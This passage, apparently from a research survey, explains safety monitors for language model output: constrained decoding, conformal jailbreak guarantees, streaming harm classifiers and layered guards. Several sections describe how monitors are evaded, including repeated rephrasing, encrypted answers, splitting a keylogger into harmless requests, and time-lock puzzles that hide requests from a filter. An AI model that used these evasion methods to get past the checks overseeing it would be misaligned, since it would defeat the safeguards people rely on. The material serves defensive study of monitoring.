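The search never accepts a token that leaves no valid ending, but it may miss a complicated valid ending and reject an acceptable token. Recovery regions computed for vehicles are often conservative in the same way, leaving out some states from which the vehicle could recover.

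The researchers tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short programming tasks. Because the filter covers only part of TypeScript, they used it only to rewrite programs that had failed to compile without it. When the models wrote programs from a description, the number that failed to compile fell by 75 percent on one set and 56 percent on the other. Enforcing the grammar alone, even perfectly, would have prevented only 9 and 5 percent of the failures. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5 percent or so, since a program can compile and still compute the wrong answer. Checking increased the typical generation time by 39 and 52 percent.

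In another task, a model wrote a loop that might finish without returning a result. The filter did not let the function end there, so the model added "return 1". As with the dose rule, the text cannot end until it has met an obligation. For languages without a completion engine, software can check less often and go back after an error. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this after each line of code in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*.

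### Token boundaries and length limits

Tokens rarely match the units of a grammar. One token may contain a quotation mark, a bracket and a comma, while a single name may take several tokens. As the continuation "ber" in the table shows, a name may be complete after "num" or may be the beginning of a longer one, so the completion engine has to allow for both. Mündler and colleagues' engine therefore reads each proposed token character by character, which also lets it work with any model's vocabulary. A filter for a password also needs to read characters, because different sequences of tokens can spell the same password.

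Length limits cause more trouble, because text in the prefix language can always be completed validly, but the completion may be longer than the space left. In one failed run, the filter kept CodeLlama from using a function that did not exist. The model generated ".toString" instead and then added one valid function call after another until it ran out of room, without finishing the program. The step-by-step check enforces a safety property, so it does not guarantee that the program will finish, which is a liveness property. Mündler and colleagues attribute the remaining compilation errors to runs like this one, which reached the token or time limit.

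*Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made little difference in tests with JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, in which lists and records can contain further lists and records. The share of outputs with the required structure stayed well below 100 percent. The models could keep opening new lists inside old ones because nothing steered them toward closing any.

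The remedy is to track the text's equivalent of braking distance, which is the fewest tokens needed to complete it. At each step, the software allows a new token only if the shortest ending after it would still fit within the length limit. Suppose the output must be a list of at most six tokens, and the list may contain digits and other lists. Each symbol is one token, and the end marker does not count.

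| Text | Tokens used | Fewest tokens to finish | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| `[[` | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| `[[[` | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| `[[[[` | 4 | 4 | 8 | No |
| `[[[7` | 4 | 3 | 7 | No |
| `[[[]` | 4 | 2 | 6 | Yes |

After three opening brackets, the model can only close them. This is equivalent to full braking and produces `[[[]]]`, which is valid but empty. Kato and Tarashima (2026) use this approach for JSON in *TruncProof*. Their software estimates the shortest valid ending at every step, and in their tests it produced valid JSON even under tight limits. They combine it with more elaborate ways of choosing tokens to keep the content accurate as well. *Stay Within Your Bounds* also steers the model by how far the output is from a valid ending.

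All these methods depend on a rule that a program can check. JSON can contain any text between quotation marks, so a file with instructions for making a poison may be valid JSON. To ban such instructions with these methods, someone would have to define precisely which texts, finished or unfinished, count as dangerous.

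## Which safety guarantees survive for text, and which are lost?

How much of the guarantee carries over to text depends on the rule that the text has to obey. There are three cases:

- An exact guarantee is possible if a program can decide whether the text obeys the rule. The rule against printing the password "tulip-4821" is an example. A correct filter stops that string whatever the language model does.
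- A statistical guarantee is possible if the monitor can only estimate whether the text obeys the rule, but someone has measured how often it errs. An example is a classifier that stops 95 percent of attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, as long as future attempts resemble the ones in the test.
- No guarantee is possible from the text alone if harm depends on facts outside it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a language model that rewrites a passage on request. A monitor can't tell whether the user is a non-native speaker improving their own writing or someone disguising plagiarism.

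### Exact guarantees cover the rule as written

Access control software decides who may open which file, and some of it now uses machine learning. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, study a design in which a learned program proposes a decision and a small fixed program, the shield, refuses every request on a list of forbidden ones. Because the shield runs last, nothing on the list gets through if the shield receives accurate information about the request, even if an attacker controls the learned program completely. The shield does not change decisions on other requests, so it does not reduce wrong approvals among them.

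The list itself may be wrong. One of the researchers and three language models read five public access policies and turned explicit restrictions, such as "only X may do Y", into entries for the list. Between 50 and 70 percent of the entries forbade something the full policy allowed. In 97 percent of conflicting cases, another rule in the policy permitted the request. Without further checks, the lists would have blocked 16 to 78 percent of what the policies allowed.

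Rules can also be too lax. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) tested a safeguard for an AI agent working with computer files. A proof checker had verified that the safeguard applied its rules correctly, but the safeguard blocked only 67 percent of the unsafe actions injected in the test, because its rules did not cover the rest. A plain list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 percent. As *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, checking a step does not establish that the specification is legitimate or that its assumptions about the environment are true.

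### Statistical guarantees depend on the test data

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, offer a statistical guarantee against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a language model out of its safety rules. Their system watches a whole conversation, because an attacker may spread a request over several harmless-looking messages. It relies on a method called conformal calibration:

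1. The developer collects conversations in which people try to jailbreak the model, and marks the last point at which stopping each one would still be in time.
2. A scoring program rates the conversation after every turn. The system stops the conversation when the score falls to a threshold.
3. The developer picks the least strict threshold that stops enough of the collected conversations in time.

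With 199 collected conversations and a 95 percent target, "enough" means 190. The system then has at least a 95 percent chance of stopping a new attack in time. This guarantee holds for any scoring program, and even a system that stops every conversation at the start meets it. However, a poor scoring program will also stop many harmless conversations.

The guarantee requires the old and new attacks to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities, as if they were all drawn at random from the same pool. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could come close to this by hiring randomly chosen teams to attack the model. But real attackers may not resemble those teams, and they can change their methods once they know what the monitor catches.

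The 95 percent is also an average, so a monitor can meet it while missing one rare kind of attack every time. A change in the mix of inputs can therefore break the guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found this in systems that answer only when they are confident enough. After a shift toward harder questions, systems with a single overall threshold exceeded their permitted error rate in 31 to 39 percent of trials. Separate thresholds for different groups of questions kept errors at or near the limit, but in one comparison the finest grouping reduced the share of questions answered from 85 to 48 percent. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that messages from other AI agents can also undermine a conformal guarantee, even when the question stays the same.

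### Retries multiply the risk

Many monitors judge one candidate at a time, and the primary controller may try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that the error rate for a single candidate can then greatly understate the risk. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe candidates, and the primary controller offers it ten unsafe candidates in turn. The chance that the monitor approves at least one is

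1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40

With fifty candidates, the chance is 92 percent. Retrying is enough to produce this, even if the primary controller is not searching for the monitor's weaknesses.

These figures assume the monitor's errors are independent. If the monitor errs on either all candidates or none, the risk stays at 5 percent. If it never errs on more than one candidate, the risk is 50 percent for ten candidates and 100 percent for twenty.

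The same calculation applies to Hu and colleagues' buffer design, which could replace a passage up to five times. If the original passage and all five replacements were harmful, a guard model that had an independent 5 percent chance of missing each one would approve one of them about 26 percent of the time.

In practice, some candidate responses are safe. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for choosing among good and bad candidates with an imperfect checker, which also applies here. Suppose a jailbreak leaves only 10 percent of a model's responses safe, and the monitor approves 90 percent of safe responses and 5 percent of harmful ones. Then 9 percent of all responses are safe and approved, and 4.5 percent are harmful and approved. If the service stops after one rejection, 4.5 percent of requests get a harmful response. If it keeps generating responses until the monitor approves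 one, a third of requests do. Running the monitor again on the same response may not fix this, because repeated checks of one response are not independent.

### Certifying a set of permitted actions

Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by having the monitor work out the whole set of permitted actions before the primary controller chooses one. Retrying then does not increase the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. They prove that this probability equals the worst-case risk of carrying out an unsafe proposal. Even a hostile controller that knows the true state and the monitor's errors can do no worse than pick an unsafe action from the set whenever there is one.

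Over T steps, the risks add up to a limit on the total:

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

Here α₁ is the risk that the permitted set at step 1 contains an unsafe action, α₂ is the same risk at step 2, and so on. The last term, η, is the remaining risk in the design, mainly that the fallback takes over as planned but fails to keep the system safe. In a classic Simplex system, the monitor has the exact state and applies a fixed rule, so every α is zero and only η remains.

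The limit holds for any primary controller, even if someone replaces it partway through a run. It requires that every action pass through the monitor and that the controller cannot cause the monitor to weaken its check. Wan and colleagues warn against waiving a check when the controller reports high confidence, because a hostile controller would always report high confidence. A text monitor would have the same weakness if it relaxed its check whenever a response described the user as a licensed chemist.

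Constrained decoding fits this scheme well. The completion engine uses fixed rules to determine which next tokens still allow a valid program, so resampling after a rejection adds no risk. A classifier in its place would have to be right about every token the model might choose. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and nothing is known about how the classifier's errors are related, keeping the total risk across all tokens at 0.0001 would require an error rate of one in a billion for each token.

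### Adding up the risk over a response

A long response needs many checks, and each one adds to the limit on the total risk. At a risk of 0.0001 per check, the limit is 0.2, before adding η, if the monitor checks each of 2,000 tokens. If it checks 100 sentences instead, the limit is 0.01.

However, checking whole sentences is not automatically safer. The system has to hold each sentence in a buffer until the check is complete, and a sentence of 20 tokens can cause harm in far more ways than a single token. A risk of 0.0001 per sentence is therefore much harder to achieve than the same risk per token. The sum of the per-token risks is also an upper bound, not a forecast. If errors were independent, the risk over 2,000 tokens would be about 18 percent, and if they tend to occur together, it could be far lower. But to guarantee a total risk of one in a million over 2,000 tokens from separate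 token checks, a developer must show that each check fails at most once in two billion times.

Wan and colleagues also give a version in which a single probability covers an uncertain fact for the whole run. Suppose a service verifies once that a user is a pharmacist, with a 0.5 percent chance of error, and a program then applies fixed rules to everything the user may see. That chance of error stays at 0.5 percent whether the response has 20 tokens or 2,000.

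### Why a learned classifier does not meet the conditions

Each α must hold for every possible history and primary controller. Engineers can sometimes achieve this for a robot, because a sensor's measurement error may have known physical limits that do not depend on the controller's commands.

A text classifier's error rate is an average over a collection of test texts. In use, the model and the user write the classifier's input, and a user can keep rephrasing a request until the classifier makes a mistake. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same text, so if it approves a single harmful text that someone can get the model to write, its error rate for that history is 100 percent. The worst-case α is then 1, and the sum provides no guarantee.

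Conformal calibration does not solve this problem. Wan and colleagues point out that calibrating a monitor on one system's behavior does not make the guarantee hold for every controller. Runtime assurance therefore loses its main attraction, a guarantee that does not depend on the controller. A new language model writes different text, so the developer has to measure the monitor's error rate again.

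### Two users with the same text

Wan and colleagues' second theorem concerns facts that the monitor cannot observe. Suppose two users ask a chatbot how to find someone's address from a phone number. One wants to send a wedding invitation to an old friend. The other is looking for a former partner who moved away to escape him. An answer is safe for the first user and dangerous for the second. Any monitor is then subject to the limit

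α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the risk of permitting the answer for the dangerous user and β is the chance of withholding it from the harmless one. The third number, δ, measures how different the information about the two users is. It is 0 if the monitor receives exactly the same information and 1 if it can always tell them apart.

If the harmless user and the dangerous user send identical text and the monitor has no other information, δ is 0 and the monitor must permit the answer equally often for both. If it permits the answer 95 percent of the time, β is 0.05 for the harmless user and α is 0.95 for the dangerous one. If their messages differ enough to make δ equal to 0.3, a monitor that permits the answer for the harmless user 95 percent of the time still permits it for the dangerous user at least 65 percent of the time.

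A better classifier cannot beat this limit, because the proof depends only on the information that reaches the monitor. The service cannot use the text to decide which user should get the answer, but safe operation is still possible. The service could offer address searches only to customers whose identity and purpose it has verified. It could give both users an answer that is safe either way, such as advice to pass a message through a mutual acquaintance. It could also refuse both, or knowingly accept some risk.

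### Limits on filtering: undecidability, codes and harmless pieces

Other limits apply even when everyone agrees on which content is harmful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments for such limits, each with its own assumptions.

When a language model writes software, a filter that blocks malware must judge what each program will do when it runs. Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide this correctly for every program. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also rules out only a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter can still reject every program it cannot verify, though it will also reject many harmless ones.

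Another argument is that a user can ask the model to encrypt its answer, for example by shifting each letter three places in the alphabet. In principle, any permitted text could be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that reads only the output and has to account for every code the user might know must permit everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any such encoding. It does not apply to a filter that also reads the user's request, as the guard model of Hu and colleagues does. The request may contain the instruction to encrypt, but the filter still has to determine what effect the instruction will have.

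The third argument is that a user can assemble something harmful from harmless pieces. Glukhov and colleagues use the example of a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. In three separate conversations, a user asks for:

- an email asking the recipient to download an attachment
- a function that saves keystrokes to a file
- a function that sends a file to another computer

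Each request has innocent uses, and a monitor that reads one conversation at a time cannot see how requests from different conversations combine. Even if a filter permits only two responses, such as "yes" and "no", a user could ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time, which would take about 8,000 questions for a text of 1,000 characters. This assumes that the model follows the user's instructions reliably and that the filter does not block the requests.

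Splitting a request also takes knowledge, and someone who doesn't know how a keylogger works may not know which pieces to ask for unless the model explains that too. The argument therefore shows that checking each response cannot guarantee safety, but not how many people could get around the check. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

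### Limits on filtering: hidden requests

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fast filter can miss a harmful request that a slower, more powerful model can interpret. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve.

One such puzzle is to square a number many times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. If n = 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divide 2^10 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2^4 = 16. With a very large n and billions of squarings, the shortcut is still fast, but experts know of no quick method for someone who doesn't know the two factors.

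The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. An ordinary text generator picks words at random. The attacker runs one with these digits in place of its random numbers, so it produces a normal-looking prompt that contains the hidden message.
3. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, and lets it through.
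4. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the filter accepts most innocent prompts. The theorem also requires a model built to look for such messages. The researchers admit this model may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Experts had considered it theoretical, but thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

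A second theorem covers filters that read the output. It uses a specially constructed definition of harm, under which a text is harmful because of an encrypted message inside it. Neither the model nor the filter can look up whether a text is harmful. The theorem holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, as long as the filter cannot break the encryption. The proof shows that some kinds of harm would escape every practical filter, but not that instructions for making a poison are among them.

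These results are weak evidence of how often today's monitors fail, because they rely on a model that nobody has built. They matter more to a developer who wants to guarantee safety. A proof like the one for Black-Box Simplex is appealing because it covers every possible primary controller, including contrived ones. Ball and colleagues rule out such a guarantee for filters that treat the model as a black box. They conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model. Their proofs show that outside filters are not enough in every case, but not that safety measures inside the model would work.

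### Layered contracts

Some researchers accept that no single monitor is enough and try to combine several in a way that still allows a calculation. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers for AI agents. Their example is a care robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

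- Before the robot looks at its surroundings, the user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours without permission.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot is certified. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls movement while the robot acts, and stops it if a resident steps into its path.

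Each layer has a contract stating what the layer assumes and what it guarantees with a certain probability. One layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If three layers have guarantees that hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three hold is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. Three layers at 99 percent each therefore give at least 97 percent, even if their failures are not independent.

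The three probabilities are difficult to estimate. Each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones, so standard statistics for independent trials do not apply. The developer also has to estimate them again after a model update. Bensalem and colleagues present the design as a position they argue for, and the estimation problem is still open.

The proposal solves less for a chatbot than for a robot. The operational and functional layers rely on sensors and physical models, but the safety of a chatbot's text depends mainly on the user layer, which requires judging meaning and intent.

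### Defense in depth

Bensalem and colleagues' layers check different things, and all of them have to work. Defense in depth instead uses several layers against the same danger, so that one can catch what another misses. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this approach in nuclear power plants, where the normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant leaves its usual range, and a shutdown system stops it in an emergency. Only the shutdown system provides strong assurance, but the limitation system helps by making disruptive emergency shutdowns rarer.

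Common-cause failures also limit the benefit of adding layers to language models. For example, two classifiers trained on similar jailbreaks may both miss a new one. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the layers' failure rates, because nobody can feasibly confirm by testing that the failures are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby limit strong assurance to systems whose final guard is conventional, thoroughly checked software. For general-purpose language models, they expect guards to provide weak assurance at best. They see better prospects in applications with a specific purpose, where developers can list the hazards and build guards against them.

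### Measured limits on false releases

A developer can also measure how often a complete system releases a wrong output. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) does this for a narrow engineering task. The system reads a written requirement and decides which sensor reading a machine should use and whether its sign is positive or negative. A small language model proposes an answer when a fixed program cannot interpret the requirement. A separate gate with no learned parts releases the answer only if both the choice of reading and the sign follow from the text under a fixed grammar.

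İşcan set the pass mark before anyone wrote the 144 test tasks. The gate released 83 answers, all correct. If the tasks are independent and typical of later ones, this gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate of false releases is below 3.54 percent. The limit applies to a whole answer, so it does not require adding up risks over tokens. In later tests outside the benchmark, the gate made one false release in 146, which is consistent with the limit but shows that the rate is not zero.

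Much lower limits require much more testing. With no failures in n independent tests, the 95 percent limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby add that, without other evidence, a system that has run for n hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running for another n hours without one.

The language model made up answers to 21 of the 22 unanswerable tasks that reached it, and the gate rejected all 21. But the gate released the same 83 answers when İşcan replaced the model's proposals with blanks, so the model had contributed nothing to them. The test therefore shows that a simple gate can block an unreliable model's made-up answers on a narrow task. It does not show that the combination is more useful than the simple parts alone.

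The gate also depended on receiving correct facts. The text alone established both facts in only 13 of the 96 answerable tasks. For the others, the system could ask the user one question, and in the main test the simulated user always answered correctly. When İşcan supplied wrong answers on these tasks, the gate released the resulting error in 169 of 431 cases. It could reject a wrong answer only if the written requirement contradicted it in a form the grammar recognized.

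## How well can a monitor tell from a partial response that it is time to switch?

A learned monitor's error rate depends on how much of the response it has read. Waiting gives it more evidence but lets more text reach the user. Developers therefore have to choose how often the monitor checks, what data it is trained on and how many warning signs should trigger a switch.

### Checking every token, every sentence or the finished response

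Checking after every token gives the earliest warning but takes the most computation. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) measured the slowdown for a small language model on one graphics card. The model alone generated 336 tokens per second, and a separate monitor of the same size cut this to 181. The paper's monitor, ToRA, shares most of its computation with the language model and reduced the speed only to 325. With SingProbe, a simpler classifier that reads the language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), the speed was 331. These figures are for a device that serves one user at a time, and ToRA's advantage may shrink when a chip handles many responses at once.

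Checking after each sentence needs far fewer checks than checking after each token. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three schedules for a monitor that takes 36 milliseconds per check. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 sentence-like chunks.

| Schedule | Delay added by the monitor |
|---|---|
| One check of the finished response | 36 ms |
| A check after each chunk, while the language model pauses | 576 ms |
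| A check after each chunk, while the language model writes the next one | 36 ms at up to 160 tokens per second; 102.5 ms at 320 |

In the third schedule, which SentGuard uses, a short buffer holds each chunk until it passes the check. At 160 tokens per second, the language model takes 62.5 ms to write ten tokens. The check of the previous chunk finishes in that time, so only the last check adds to the wait.

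The 36 ms for a single final check does not include the much longer wait while the language model writes the whole response. If the service streams the response instead, the user has received all of it before the monitor runs.

### Labels and stopping rules

A monitor trained only on finished responses does worse on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained such a monitor and measured its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful responses caught) and has a maximum of 100. The monitor scored 92.8 on finished responses but only 78.6 when it judged the growing text after every token. It still caught 98 percent of harmful responses, but about a third of its alarms were false.

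Training on partial responses requires labels that show where the harm begins, and these are expensive to produce by hand. Researchers have found several ways around this:

- **Labeling by word type.** For their Streaming Content Monitor, Li and colleagues had a language model mark the harmful sentences in a collection of 29,000 responses. A program then labeled every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. This is crude, because a harmful sentence also contains harmless nouns.
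- **Copying another monitor.** ToRA's developers used an existing monitor to find the first unsafe token in each harmful training response. ToRA can therefore inherit that monitor's mistakes. In a small trial without these starting points, it caught about as many harmful responses but typically raised the alarm 25 tokens after the harm began instead of 5.
- **Cutting responses at sentence ends.** Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the first unsafe sentence. On one benchmark, adding the partial conversations raised the share of harmful responses caught in the first sentence from 54 to 83 percent.
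- **Using no token labels.** Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, started from a monitor built for finished responses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of simpler features, and picked the features (typically 32) that best separated unsafe from safe examples. NExT-Guard adds up their strength at each token and stops the response when the total passes a threshold.

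Many monitors wait for more than one suspicious token because a single one is weak evidence. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced Qwen3Guard-Stream, which classifies each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe and flags the response after two unsafe tokens in a row. Its strict mode counts controversial tokens as unsafe.

The Streaming Content Monitor instead stops the response once it has flagged a total of k tokens as harmful. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84 to 98 percent and recall fell from about 99 to 91 percent. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support. Since the count never goes down, a long harmless response has more chances to reach k than a short one.

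### Results on recorded responses

The largest Streaming Content Monitor scored 97.5 on Li and colleagues' own test data. On average, it raised the alarm after the first 18 percent of a response. Harmful responses in that data average about 415 words, so a user would typically have received around 75 words by then. The monitor did less well on three other sets of responses, where Fang and colleagues measured an average F1 score of 74.5.

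Yu and colleagues counted how many harmful responses each monitor caught within the first two sentences. These are averages over five benchmarks:

| Monitor | Harmful responses caught within two sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard, built for finished responses | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, built for finished responses | 77.9% | 18.5% |
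| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model | 66.3% | 17.8% |

SentGuard was the most accurate by both measures, but its developers created one of the benchmarks. The test also counts sentences from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins, so a monitor gets credit for flagging an opening that is still harmless.

NExT-Guard had an average F1 score of 84.3 on three sets of responses, compared with 77.0 for the best of the other streaming monitors. The whole lead came from one set, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. It scored lower on another set, 81.2 against 84.6.

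Zibakhsh and colleagues tested ToRA on 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5 percent or at most 1 percent of a separate set of safe responses.

| Monitor | Caught at 5% limit | Median delay | Caught at 1% limit | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
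| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |

ToRA was about as accurate as the separate monitor and used a small fraction of the computation. However, its false-alarm limits did not hold on other data. The threshold meant to flag 5 percent of safe responses flagged 8.3 percent of a different set.

Five tokens, or about four words, can reveal a short password, someone's name or the one ingredient a reader was missing, but not a full set of instructions. They may also be harmless, because annotators marked whole sentences and an unsafe sentence often begins with neutral words such as "The first thing you need". Five tokens was the median delay, so half of the delays were at least that long, and ToRA never flagged 16 percent of the responses.

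The benchmark has a more serious weakness as a test of switching mid-response. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) note in *Predict, Don't React* that the first sentence is already unsafe in 91 percent of the 813 responses. A monitor can therefore do well by recognizing a dangerous request and an opening that complies with it. The benchmark gives little evidence of how well a monitor handles responses that begin harmlessly and become dangerous later.

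### Recognizing harm and forecasting it

Most of these monitors learn to recognize harm that is already in the text. In the terms of runtime assurance, they estimate whether the prefix is still in the constraint set. Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard to forecast harm instead. They produced its training labels in three steps:

1. They cut a response off at some token and had four language models write four continuations each.
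2. An existing monitor scored each of the 16 completed responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful).
3. The average of the 16 scores became the label for the prefix.

Suppose a response begins "Sure! Here is how to get into your neighbor's Wi-Fi:" and 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 while the rest score 0. The label is then 0.75, although the response has not explained anything yet. If the response so far is only "Sure!", most continuations might be harmless and the label would be low. In use, StreamGuard estimates this number without generating any continuations.

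On the same 813 responses, StreamGuard flagged 92.6 percent by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9 percent. Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size and in strict mode, flagged 89.9 percent by that point and missed 7.9 percent. The two flagged nearly the same share of harmless responses that sound dangerous, 4.5 and 4.6 percent. Forecasting thus brought a modest gain without more false positives, though this benchmark usually leaves little time to forecast.

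Estimating a recovery region requires a forecast, because the region depends on what can still happen after the prefix. StreamGuard's score doesn't quite estimate that region, because its continuations come from ordinary language models and so predict what the primary controller would write, not what the fallback would write. The Wi-Fi opening gets a high score, even though a fallback that stops there can still keep the response safe. "Take two tablets every four hours" may get a low score, because most models would go on to give the daily maximum, but a fallback that stops there would leave it out. A developer could estimate the recovery region with the same method by having the fallback write the continuations.

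An average can also be low when harm is rare but possible, because one harmful continuation out of 16 gives a score of only about 0.06. Kavumba and colleagues also trained a version on the worst of the 16 scores, which is closer to the cautious reasoning in a Simplex proof. It raised the alarm in time in 95.1 percent of cases, but it flagged 6.8 percent of the harmless responses instead of 4.5 percent.

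*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to cancel false positives. A sensitive phrase such as "how to overdose" can set off a token-level monitor even in advice on preventing an overdose. When FreoStream's first monitor raises an alarm, a second one predicts in outline how the text will continue and then classifies the response itself. The system blocks the response only if both monitors classify it as unsafe.

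With GPT-4o as the language model, this system refused 7.2 percent of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 28.7 percent without the forecast. The forecast did not help against jailbreaks, which succeeded 12.5 percent of the time with it and 12.0 percent without it. This is expected, since the second monitor can only cancel alarms. The language model also keeps writing until the second monitor has finished, so a correct alarm takes effect later.

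An early alarm may reflect either foresight or overreaction. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses and found that Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor often raised the alarm before that token. They interpret this as overreaction to keywords, but an early alarm is useful for switching if the response does become harmful. Distinguishing foresight from overreaction would also require testing the monitors on harmless responses with the same openings.

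### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 83.6 percent of harmful responses and flags 5 percent of safe ones, as in the ToRA test, would catch about 84 of the 100. It would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 safe responses, so about 98 percent of its alarms would be false.

In general, if a share p of responses is harmful and the monitor flags a share d of the harmful ones and f of the safe ones, then

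share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

The same monitor can therefore look excellent on a balanced benchmark and poor in use:

| Share of responses that are harmful | False alarms at 5% limit (83.6% caught) | False alarms at 1% limit (59.5% caught) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2% |
| 3.66% | 61% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |

The middle row uses the rate of harmful responses measured in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which collected 41,944 responses from seven openly available language models. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66 percent of the responses were harmful. The share in a real service is probably even lower, because ordinary users send far fewer malicious prompts. In Li and colleagues' collection, about 44 percent of the responses are harmful,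 and the Streaming Content Monitor's precision was 97 percent. With the same error rates and 3.66 percent harmful responses, its precision would be about 62 percent.

Mishra and colleagues also tested five existing classifiers on their data. Without further training, at least half of each classifier's alarms were false. After training on similar data, the best one caught 88 percent of harmful responses, and 25 percent of its alarms were false. The classifiers' scores for ranking harmful responses above safe ones were about 85 to 95 percent as high with the first 30 percent of a response as with all of it. The researchers did not run a monitor that stops responses, so they could not report how many safe ones it would have cut off.

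The number of false positives a service can accept depends on its fallback. Cutting off a harmless answer is worse for the user than having another model finish it.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

One way to reduce false positives is to have a monitor that needs little computation raise many alarms and a better monitor review them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this approach against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, which had one classifier for the user's request and another for the response as it streamed. Both learned from artificial examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about harmful and permitted content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who developed the system's successor, report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that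 the first system refused 0.38 percent of real traffic and increased computation by 23 percent.

The successor first scores every exchange as Claude writes, using a linear probe, a weighted sum of Claude's own activations. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude computes the activations anyway. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the request and response together, and whether the system refuses depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

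Anthropic tried this on a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, about 550 went to the second stage and the system flagged 5 for refusal. Those 5 include any correct refusals, so the false-positive rate was probably no higher than 0.05 percent. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that reads every exchange in full.

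This rate is a hundred times lower than the 5 percent limit in the ToRA test, but the two are not comparable because most of Claude's traffic has nothing to do with weapons, whereas safety benchmarks contain many safe responses on sensitive subjects. Anthropic's classifiers also cover a much narrower range of harm.

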